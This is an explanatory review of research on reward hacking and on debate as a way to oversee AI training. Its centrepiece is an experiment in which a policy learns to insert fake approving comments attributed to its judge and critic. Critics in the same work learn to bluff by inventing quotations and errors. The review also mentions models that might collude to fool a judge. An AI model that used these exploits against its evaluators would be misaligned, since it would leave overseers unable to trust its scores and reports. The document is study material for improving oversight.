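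*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model for mathematics at every policy step. A rule-based checker picks one of the policy's correct solutions, and an assistant model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original higher. The checker suits this task because 96% of the solutions it accepts are correct, although it recognises only 63% of all correct solutions.

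A 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 54.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With a fixed reward model, it collapsed around step 120, when its rewards jumped to nearly the maximum, and ended at 38.9%. With updates to the reward model, it reached 58.0% without collapsing. The reward model's accuracy on a standard test stayed close to 90% throughout, so the updates made it harder to exploit but not noticeably more accurate. One likely reason is that the two solutions in each pair share their style and most of their wording, so the reward model has little to learn from except correctness. Training on the checker alone gave 57.5%, so the practical gain is small.

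*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) presents PARED, a method that needs no answer key. PARED trains a *discriminator* to tell human demonstrations from the policy's responses, and rewards the policy for responses that pass as human. As the policy changes, a fixed discriminator can keep rewarding features that no longer separate the two, so PARED keeps refitting it to recent responses. Because the discriminator judges only who wrote the text, it penalizes an exploit even if every reward model scores it highly, but it also penalizes a good response that no person would have written.

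*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model frozen and trains a detector alongside the adversary. The detector learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. A detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. Attacks also transferred, since an adversary trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic too. This is more encouraging than the weak transfer between Adv-RM's targets, although it is transfer between tasks rather than between reward models.

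The clearest evidence on whether new exploits appear comes from work on tasks without answer keys. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. Every five training steps, a large language model read 32 of the policy's responses with their scores, looked for a flaw that the reward model seemed to reward, and described it in words. From then on, a judge checked every response for that flaw and subtracted 0.5 points if it was present.

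With the reward model alone, the policy's score peaked at 3.69 out of 6 on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling conversations, and fell to 3.37 after 200 steps. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The model that wrote the penalties also judged this benchmark, but the gains at the end of training were at least as large with two other judges. In a second task, creative writing, the policy trained without penalties ended up using the word "galactic" in almost all of its stories, whatever the prompt.

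New flaws appeared throughout the counselling run, and the list of penalties grew to 20, with the last added at step 187. Rarer habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, while the most common ones continued at a low rate.

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether retraining could replace the penalties. They built about 15,000 pairs that ranked a response with none of the listed flaws above one with at least one, and added these to the 30,000 original training examples. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% versus 78.5%). A policy trained against it still overoptimized, and it developed mostly different flaws from the first set.

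The counselling policy needed only a high score, whereas Adv-RM's adversary also needed responses that a second reward model rejected. This difference could explain why Adv-RM's attack found nothing after two rounds. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling policy's replies came to begin with "Okay", a pattern that another reward model trained on the same preferences might well have accepted. The counselling result comes from a single task, but it agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that some overoptimization persists after every retraining.

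Updating the reward more often may not solve this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle into a new, better-hidden form of reward hacking. The subtler errors in Kirchner and colleagues' later rounds are a small example. Baldo and colleagues' penalties have a similar weakness, because they apply only after a flaw has appeared in several responses and the model reading those responses has recognised it.

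## How a debate opponent differs from an extra reward model

A debate critic reads each answer as the policy produces it, so it can object to a flaw the first time it appears, which Baldo and colleagues' penalties couldn't do. But a critic can only change the judge's score, whereas an extra reward model adds a score of its own.

### Many objections, one judge

An ensemble that uses the minimum rule gives answer a the score

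min over j of R_j(a),

where R_j(a) is member j's score. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, wrote the ideal version of debate in a similar form. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for answer a after reading critique c, the answer is worth

min over c of J(a, c),

which is its score after the most damaging critique that anyone could write. The proposer does best with the answer for which this minimum is highest.

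The following comparison of the two formulas is an inference, not a published result. Under both, an exploit succeeds only if it passes every test. Each critique in effect turns the judge into a slightly different evaluator, so debate resembles an ensemble with one member for every possible critique. An ensemble of five reward models applies five tests, all fixed before the policy writes anything, whereas a critic chooses from vastly more tests after reading the answer.

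But no critic can try every critique, so a real debate uses only the most damaging one the critic finds. The minimum also includes false objections, which lower the scores of good answers, so debate helps only if critiques lower the scores of exploits more. In the invented example below, the judge prefers the exploit without a critique.

| Answer | Judge alone | After a true objection | After the best false objection | Debate score |
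|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.80 | none exists | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Exploit | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Debate reverses the judge's ranking here. With a more gullible judge, the false objection might lower the good answer's score to 0.20, and the exploit would rank above it again. The minimum rule has a milder form of this problem, because an ensemble member underrates a good answer by accident, whereas a critic earns reward for making the judge underrate it.

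An ensemble scores an answer with several reward models, whereas debate relies on one judge to assess every critique. If the judge ignores all objections of a certain kind, a better critic can't help by finding more of them. A developer could use several judges and take the lowest score across all judges and critiques, but an exploit would still succeed if every judge ignored the objections to it.

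### The argument from ensembles

The results on ensembles suggest a pessimistic argument about debate. A second evaluator removes an exploit only if it assesses that exploit differently from the first. Language models share many errors, even when different companies train them. A critic is also a language model, so adding one should leave in place the exploits that depend on shared errors. This argument is a reconstruction, as are the replies not attributed to a named source.

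The claim about differing assessments holds for reward models, but in debate the relevant comparison is between the judge's scores before and after it reads the critic's objection. The objection can change the judge's score even if the critic, asked for a score, would have given the same one the judge initially gave.

This is possible because the critic has to find what is wrong with a particular answer rather than score it, and its reward rises as the judge's score falls. In the setup used by Kenton and colleagues, the critic can also reason in private before writing its objection. The objection makes the judge's task easier, because checking a flaw that someone has pointed out usually takes less work than finding it.

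*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that the critic still needs some advantage over the judge. But the study didn't train its critics to debate, and training might give them that advantage.

There is good evidence that models share many errors, but it concerns their answers or scores. Two models that both accept a faulty proof at first may not both accept it after checking each line for a mistake. Correlations between answers or scores don't show how often such a check would find the mistake.

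The critic may resemble the proposer more closely than one ensemble member resembles another, because a single policy often plays both roles. This similarity is partly an advantage in debate, whereas identical members would make an ensemble useless. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post about a newer form of debate, Irving argues that the opponent needs the proposer's knowledge, so the two should be similar models and the opponent should be given either the proposer's reasoning or the material the proposer worked from. Otherwise a stronger proposer could make arguments that the opponent can't answer. Kenton and colleagues' critic roughly meets this condition, since it shares the proposer's weights and is given the question, though not the proposer's private reasoning.

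A critic that shares the policy's weights protects better against deliberate deception than against unintentional mistakes. It can recognise any wrong step that the policy can, but it has no basis for objecting to a step that the policy mistakenly treats as correct. Ensembles need members that make different mistakes, whereas debate needs players with the same knowledge and opposed rewards.

Even if the critic finds the flaw, the judge may not respond. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train critics to convince the judge, but the critics learned slowly, perhaps because the judge was "too noisy and stubborn". False objections can also make a judge doubt a true one. Arcadia Alignment's critics had no private reasoning, so they often raised and withdrew several objections before finding a real flaw. The researchers report that the judge was very suspicious of the critic by then.

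The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only for shared exploits where no objection would correct the judge, or where the critic can't find one that would.

### Which exploits an objection can reach

The table sorts four example exploits by these two conditions. Its last column contains predictions, not experimental results.

| Exploit | Does a critique exist that would correct the judge? | Can the critic find it? | Does debate remove the exploit? |
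|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer | Yes, if the judge overlooked the padding | Yes | Usually |
| Wrong algebra step | Yes | Often | If the critic finds the step |
| Mistaken belief that critic and judge share | Only if it brings evidence the judge can check | Rarely | Rarely |
| Long argument with a flaw that nobody can locate | Yes | No | Not under the usual rules |

Debate has its clearest advantage over an ensemble when the exploit is padding. Ensemble members tend to overrate length together, but a critic in a debate can say, for example, that the last three paragraphs repeat the first and that none of them answers the question. The judge can confirm this by rereading the answer.

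The objection works only if the judge overlooked the padding. A judge may agree that the answer is repetitive and still prefer it, because its training or instructions favour thoroughness. The preference for length is then part of the judge's standard, so pointing out the length won't change the score. The same preference can make the judge favour long critiques.

In the algebra example, suppose a two-page solution replaces (x + 3)² with x² + 9 and the judge misses it. The critic may have to check every line to find the mistake, but the judge can confirm it just by setting x = 1, which gives 16 on one side and 10 on the other. An ensemble whose members all miss the mistake would accept the solution.

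Arcadia Alignment published a similar case from a programming benchmark. The task was to compute the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on N arms of M points each, starting from the centre where the arms meet. A program used the wrong formula, N·M·(N·M + N − 1). One critique tested several small cases, concluded that the formula gave the right value in each, and left the judge's score at 0.59. A stronger critique claimed that the right answer for two arms of one point each is 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's score fell to zero.

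The right answer for that case is 5. The first step reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes another four steps on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but its own number was wrong too, and the judge accepted it. This judge answered with a single word and no written reasoning, so it had little chance to check the calculation. Such a judge may also accept a wrong number as evidence against a good program.

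On another programming problem, even the strongest critique failed to give an input on which a faulty program would go wrong. The critic named a plausible weakness in the program's search method, but reported that the program correctly handled the inputs the critic tried. A critic can therefore suspect a flaw without being able to demonstrate it. For this problem, selecting more damaging critiques made the chosen programs less accurate.

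### Mistaken beliefs that the critic and judge share

Suppose the policy and the judge both learned an outdated rule of law. If the proposer states the outdated rule, the critic has no objection. If the proposer states the current rule, the critic can cite the outdated one against it, and the judge will agree. Debate then trains the policy towards the mistake, much as an ensemble would if all its members had learned the same mistake. The critic could still correct the judge by citing evidence the judge can check, such as the text of the current law, but a critic that learned the old rule has little reason to look for it.

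In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving explains why choosing the order of questions well cannot by itself correct for a systematically biased judge. Debate is a shortcut for evaluating a large argument without checking every part. With such a judge, checking every part could still give the wrong answer, and a perfect shortcut would give the same answer.

A proposed rule would let debate tolerate some wrong judgments. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. The rule lets the opponent change the judge's answers on up to that fraction. If ε is 1%, the proposer can win only with an argument that survives whichever 1% of judgments the opponent changes. This result assumes that the players have unlimited computing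 power.

The rule also depends on which questions the 1% refers to. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer almost every debate towards those questions. Policies similarly move towards responses that reward models overrate. A comment on the post suggests that the rule can also defeat true answers. All the judgments relevant to one narrow topic might make up less than 1% of questions, so the opponent could overwrite every one of them.

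### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the simplest debates, the critic writes a single objection. For longer arguments, Irving, Christiano and Amodei's original proposal uses recursion. The proposer splits a claim into subclaims that together imply it, and the critic picks one to dispute. The proposer then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough to judge. The judge follows only one path through the argument, so a short debate could in principle settle a very large question, provided the critic knows which subclaims to pick.

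In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described testing debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that a few bad steps are responsible, but neither knows which steps.

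One of their examples, slightly adapted here, concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Standard tests can easily show that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but finding those factors is extremely hard. A dishonest proposer claims that the number has no such factors and splits the claim into two parts, that there is none below some number X and that there is none between X and the number's square root. The proposer chooses X so that the smallest factor is equally likely to be in either range.

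The critic knows that one of the two subclaims is false. If it could always tell which, it could find the factor by repeated halving, so in practice it has to guess. Over 20 rounds, a guessing critic picks the false subclaim every time in about one debate in a million. In the others, the proposer ends up defending a true statement and wins.

The judge could rule against any argument that the critic says must contain a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct proof. The two cases look nearly the same to the judge because almost every step that anyone checks in an obfuscated argument is right, as is every step in a correct proof.

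Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example to fool a judge, because an honest debater could probably explain why the proof behind the test is easier to check than the factoring claim. But for the physics questions, they could build dishonest arguments that seemed indistinguishable from honest ones. Their method starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends each point in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has assumed enough false but plausible claims to support almost anything.

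Long, fragile arguments aren't a reliable sign of dishonesty. Writing out less than half of one honest argument took about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only if checking steps at random would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

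An extra reward model could in principle handle this kind of exploit better than a critic. If it had learned to recognise a false conclusion, it could give that conclusion a low score without locating the bad step, whereas a critic with the same knowledge has to show the judge where the argument fails. This comparison is again an inference, and the ensemble benefits only if some member has learned what the others have missed.

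### Making the proposer locate the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the error. The proposer, now called the prover, still splits a claim into subclaims. The opponent, now called the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims instead of picking one subclaim to dispute. These probabilities also determine a probability for each subclaim on its own. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

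In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. If the prover correctly said whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, it gains in proportion to the estimator's error. If not, it loses the same amount. In earlier rounds, the prover gains by pointing out that the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims don't fit its earlier probability for the main claim. The stakes rise each round, so the estimator loses more from an error exposed late than it gained in all the earlier rounds.

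Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to be true, and neither player knows which one is false. The estimator can assume that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so it gives each subclaim a probability of 90% and the main claim a probability of zero. If the prover picks a subclaim, it will probably be a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 0.01. A prover that can't locate the flaw therefore gains almost nothing.

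Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator strategy keeps the prover's average reward low. They describe the computation this takes as comparable to the prover's, but it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split claims into only a few subclaims per round.

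An honest prover has a guarantee only if its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim holds if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning it would require a quarter of the supporting studies to be wrong. If a randomly chosen quarter are wrong, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong but the claim certainly fails, so ρ is 4. A 100-step proof fails if any step is wrong. If exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be that step, each has a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 100.

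The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of two, this is 1/64 for the argument from studies and 1/1,000,000 for the proof. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original theorem's definition of stability.

The protocol thus resists obfuscation by rejecting arguments that are too delicate, even correct ones. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the formal result but argued that it doesn't solve the original examples. A judge can always avoid deception by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was to accept the honest arguments that look the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have only delicate arguments. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the new protocol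 for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the rules. The opponent can either win at once by showing that the proposer's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a subclaim to dispute. Suppose the proposer says that two-thirds of the relevant papers support a claim, when in truth most don't. At least a quarter of the papers it cites in support must then be wrong or misdescribed, so an opponent that picks one at random has at least a 25% chance of catching the lie. Ten independent tries would catch it about 94% of the time. If the proposer instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one could reverse the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the opponent can win by pointing out that the majority depends on a single paper.

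Under these rules, honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. The number of debates needed grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about a thousand debates, multiplied by a modest extra factor. Checking every branch of a five-level argument in which each claim has 99 subclaims would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

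Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can collect judgments but can't use any pattern in them. Delicate arguments, honest and obfuscated alike, will therefore still take a lot of work to check unless researchers find such patterns or another method of checking.

### Whether training finds the right strategy

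Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good strategy for the estimator exists, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Their proof constructs the strategy step by step, and each step uses the correct answers. In practice nobody has those answers, so the construction can't be used for training.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models as both players on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The main runs used a model with 1 billion parameters for each role, and others used 3 billion and 8 billion. A stronger language model stood in for the human judge. During training, the estimator also received that model's labels for whether individual subclaims were true, which is more help than the theory assumes. The prover learned by reinforcement learning.

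Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims were often barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and its average reward stayed near or below zero.

Guan and Hou say the theory requires well-calibrated estimates, stable arguments, players that respond well to each other, and a reliable judge, and they report that none of these conditions held. They attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find, not just to small models. They don't think these results refute the theory.

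The evidence for a structural mismatch is weak. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed it. That is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that the players converged on strategies that exploit the estimator, since a prover that hardly changed can't have learned much about exploiting it. The models may simply have been too weak to split a claim into sensible parts, and Guan and Hou list model size and computing power among their limitations. They also kept the debates shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test whether a trained estimator can resist obfuscation.

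## The Google DeepMind experiment on debate training

Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on the shortest version of debate, a solution followed by one objection. The training changed the policy a great deal, whereas Guan and Hou's players hardly learned their complicated game. Matching runs without a critic show what the critic added.

### Design

The problems came from a private collection of competition mathematics similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, an exam for strong secondary-school students. Kenton and colleagues used a random half for training and held out the other half for measurement. The policy, a fine-tuned model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its weights frozen. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that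 level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The researchers chose this arrangement because developers may well use each generation of models to train the next.

Every problem had a reference answer, but in the debate runs the researchers used it only to measure how often the proposer was right and how often the judge noticed, not to set the reward. They compared debate with a baseline in which the judge read the solution without a critique. In a third kind of run, a program replaced the judge and rewarded the proposer for matching the reference answer, which gives a rough ceiling for what a judge's rewards could achieve.

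The judge's eight votes on each solution amount to an ensemble whose outputs are averaged. But all eight come from one model reading the same text, so averaging them removes only the random variation between votes.

To train both roles at once, the procedure randomly picks either the solution turn or the critique turn for each problem. It samples several versions of that turn, continues each to a verdict, and updates the policy according to which versions received more reward. About half of each batch therefore trains the policy to solve problems, and the rest trains it to criticise solutions.

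### Measuring the judge

The researchers tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the reference answers. Write TP for the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN for the right answers it rejects, FP for the wrong answers it accepts and TN for the wrong answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

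A value of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right. In the invented example below, three judges each assess 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly careful | 60 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 75% | 0.38 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 72 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 73% | 0 |
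| Fooled by the critic | 15 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 35% | 0 |

The second judge accepts 96% of right answers and 96% of wrong ones, so its verdicts are useless as a reward. Its share of correct verdicts is still almost as high as the careful judge's, because most of the answers are right. The coefficient reveals this problem and the opposite one in the third row, where the judge rejects 80% of right and wrong answers alike.

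Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training. The coefficient could also fall only because the policy's remaining mistakes became harder to spot, so it is necessary to measure the proposer's accuracy too.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

The baseline followed the familiar overoptimization curve. Its reward kept rising, the judge's coefficient fell steadily, and the proposer's accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy rose more slowly to a plateau. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% with true rewards. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and true rewards.

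A lead of two percentage points is small, and the statistics probably overstate how certain it is. The researchers pooled three baseline runs, which differed only in their random seed, and four debate runs, which differed in the limit on the critic's words or in the prompt. They put the probability that debate's true peak is higher at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also used the reference answers to find each run's peak. A run that stays near its best accuracy for longer has more chances of a lucky high reading, so this method may favour debate slightly.

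The plateau matters more in practice, as Kenton and colleagues emphasise, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

This comparison is weakened by the fact that the two methods did not train the proposer equally fast. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut debate's learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower training alone would postpone exploits, and they report no baseline run at the lower rate. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, since slowing the baseline should delay its peak without raising it much. Debate's accuracy had also levelled off by about 40% of the way through training, so the proposer had stopped improving by then.

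Matches between players from different stages of training support this. The researchers set each proposer against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for each critic. Proposers improved until about 40% of the way through training and critics until about 25%. After that the results stayed fairly steady, with no clear sign that the two players were cycling through the same strategies.

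With true rewards, the policy earned much more on its training problems than on held-out ones, and the gap grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. With a judge, the gap was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skill depends more on the question. This would help explain why a policy learns exploits so readily, since it can learn one from a few problems and use it on all the others.

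### Which exploits disappeared

In the baseline, the policy learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or the critic, that approved the solution. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge's weights never changed.

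Late in a baseline run, the policy gave a wrong solution to a problem about a secretary who receives nine letters during the day, numbered in order of arrival. Each new letter goes on top of the pile, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, letter 8 is finished, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters. The policy assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. Each of letters 1 to 7 would then be either finished or not, which gives 2⁷, or 128, orders. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are finished. The solution also included an imagined review in which the judge followed every step and the critic found no flaws. The real judge repeated the policy's reasoning and accepted the answer.

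The proposer's instructions mentioned both a judge and an opponent, which may have given it the idea of impersonating them. When trained with a real critic, the proposer had stopped the impersonation by late in training, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

The critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge, and it quibbled about the wording of the problem, for example whether the numbers should be real or complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

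In a debate from about two-thirds of the way through training, the critic made a useful objection. The problem asked for the smallest possible value of a product, which is about 15.97. The proposer calculated a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it, which gave about 15.86. A judge could hardly reject that number for looking wrong. In under 100 words, the critic objected that at this limit, an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one real solution. The judge confirmed the objection and rejected the answer without being able to solve the problem itself. It tried several methods and never found the minimum.

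In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution had mishandled a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. The researchers selected these examples, and their analysis of the transcripts was partly automated. They say they don't fully understand which exploits debate prevents or why it keeps the judge accurate.

### The limit on the critic's words

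Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's responses. In early runs without a limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the judge, which was biased towards long texts, sided with the critic on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed (third row of the table above). When the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, so the proposer learns little.

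The solution was to limit each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt states the limit, and training subtracts a penalty proportional to any excess. The limit does not apply to the critic's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar training curves and peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

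Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. In a post about the experiment, they attribute this partly to the advantage the critic gets from writing second.

The researchers don't regard every dishonest critique as a failure. At deployment, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so bluffing by the critic is acceptable if it pushes the proposer to give better first answers. But bluffing can hide real objections. The 150-word limit is also a drawback, because a subtle mistake may take longer to explain.

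The limit also addresses only length. Even with it, critics used bold type and capital letters and called flaws catastrophic or irrefutable, although the judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language. Instructing the critic to be honest didn't help either. Critics were prompted either to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious errors, or to make the strongest case against the solution. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was right. By the end they rarely did, and they behaved the same way under both prompts.

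### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than fifty words. The judge could rarely have solved the problems alone, so it had to rely more on what the players told it. They compared the baseline, debate with one critique, and debate in which the proposer also wrote a short rebuttal before the verdict.

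The weakened judge stayed accurate longest with a rebuttal, and longer with a critique alone than in the baseline. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order, and with a rebuttal it came close to the level debate had achieved with the standard judge. A rebuttal had made no difference for the standard judge in early tests, apparently because one critique was enough to keep it accurate.

The transcripts are less reassuring. With one critique and the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. When the proposer could reply, it used capital letters and accusations of its own, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In one such debate, the critic named no error but urged the judge to examine a derivative. The proposer replied that the derivative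 was standard and correct, and the judge rightly accepted the solution.

Rebuttals seem to matter less when the players are untrained. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reports that judges were about as accurate without rebuttals when one model answered and another judged. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. The post leaves open whether rebuttals help during training. Because training teaches critics to bluff, a chance to respond could become more useful as training continues.

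The weakened judge also helps show whether debate removes exploits or delays them. The weakened judge's coefficient with a rebuttal started lower than the standard judge's with a single critique, then fell at a similar rate. The standard judge was therefore also losing accuracy, though slowly. Debate may have removed the impersonation, but some errors were still growing under the pressure of training.

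### Players told to mislead

In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. It did so at first, sometimes clumsily; one solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy began much lower than in the ordinary runs, but training raised it to a similar peak, with or without a critic. By then the proposer was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems, presumably because right answers won the judge's votes more easily. After the peak, debate was again more robust than the baseline.

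With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, the judge kept believing them, and the verdicts became less accurate. But the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in debate with ordinary prompts. Although many verdicts were wrong, the reward evidently still favoured right answers often enough for the proposer to learn from it.

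Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. Reinforcement learning can easily override a prompt, but a policy that learned to deceive in earlier training might keep doing so. The policy also needs to start out willing to compete. Kenton and colleagues warn in the post that already misaligned models could collude during a debate to fool the judge.

### Alternatives that failed

Two simpler changes to the baseline made it worse. In the first, the judge compared two of the policy's solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. This was meant to make wrong solutions less convincing by showing them beside correct ones, but the policy exploited the judge faster because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to write its solution as numbered steps of limited length, which the judge could check one at a time.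 Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

In early tests, debate also performed similarly to the baseline or worse when either the judge could declare a draw or the critic was frozen instead of trained alongside the proposer. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic is essential, though results from other experiments conflict on this point.

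These failures suggest that what the critic learned to write helped stop the impersonation exploit, although the evidence on frozen critics is only preliminary. Any real critique that follows a fake comment from an approving critic could make that comment look less plausible. But a frozen critic also supplies a second text, and it did no better than the baseline.

### A different role for the same model

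The critic had the same weights as the proposer, so it should have shared most of its misconceptions. But it had the opposite goal and wrote text for the judge to read, and the most common exploit disappeared. This suggests that a different role can help even when the model is the same.

Whether debate can correct an error depends mainly on what the critic knows that the judge overlooks, and in this experiment the critic was potentially the stronger model. To check this, the researchers froze the proposer and used reference answers to train the policy to classify the proposer's solutions as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it instead for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's response to what the critic wrote was apparently a bigger obstacle than the critic's ability to recognise wrong answers. The second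 task was also harder than ordinary debate in one respect, because the critic had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that the critic and the judge share. The surviving shortcuts could be such errors, since a policy that wrongly trusts a shortcut as proposer will probably trust it as critic too. Alternatively, the critic may have noticed the shortcuts but failed to persuade the judge. It is also unclear which explanation accounts for the remaining 2.6-point accuracy gap between debate and training with true rewards. The researchers also did not compare debate with a panel of different judges, which might have caught some of the same exploits.

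The policy and the judge also came from the same family, with similar architectures and training data. A person, or a model from another developer, might overlook different flaws and respond differently to a critic's objections. Debate also took more training steps than the baseline to reach its peak. Training the policy and the critic in one set of weights may have made each role learn less well, but giving the critic separate weights would double the memory needed.

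Competition mathematics is an unusual task that only partly favours debate. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, not whether the argument is sound. If the critic finds a flawed step, the judge may still need to work out the answer itself, because bad reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. On the other hand, a mathematical objection is usually either valid or not. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when the question involves values or has no agreed answer.

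Kenton and colleagues plan to study such tasks next. Because these tasks have no answer key, they suggest measuring progress with a more powerful language model that takes no part in training. The gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment was used this way, and the policy's exploit also worked on it.

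## Other debate experiments and the judge errors that critics exploit

Kenton and colleagues used one task and one family of models, and debate worked only after they limited the critic's words. Results from experiments with other models and rules mostly support the idea that an objection can help a weak judge reward better answers. The results differ on whether developers need to train the critic, and in one experiment a trained critic again learned to exploit the judge.

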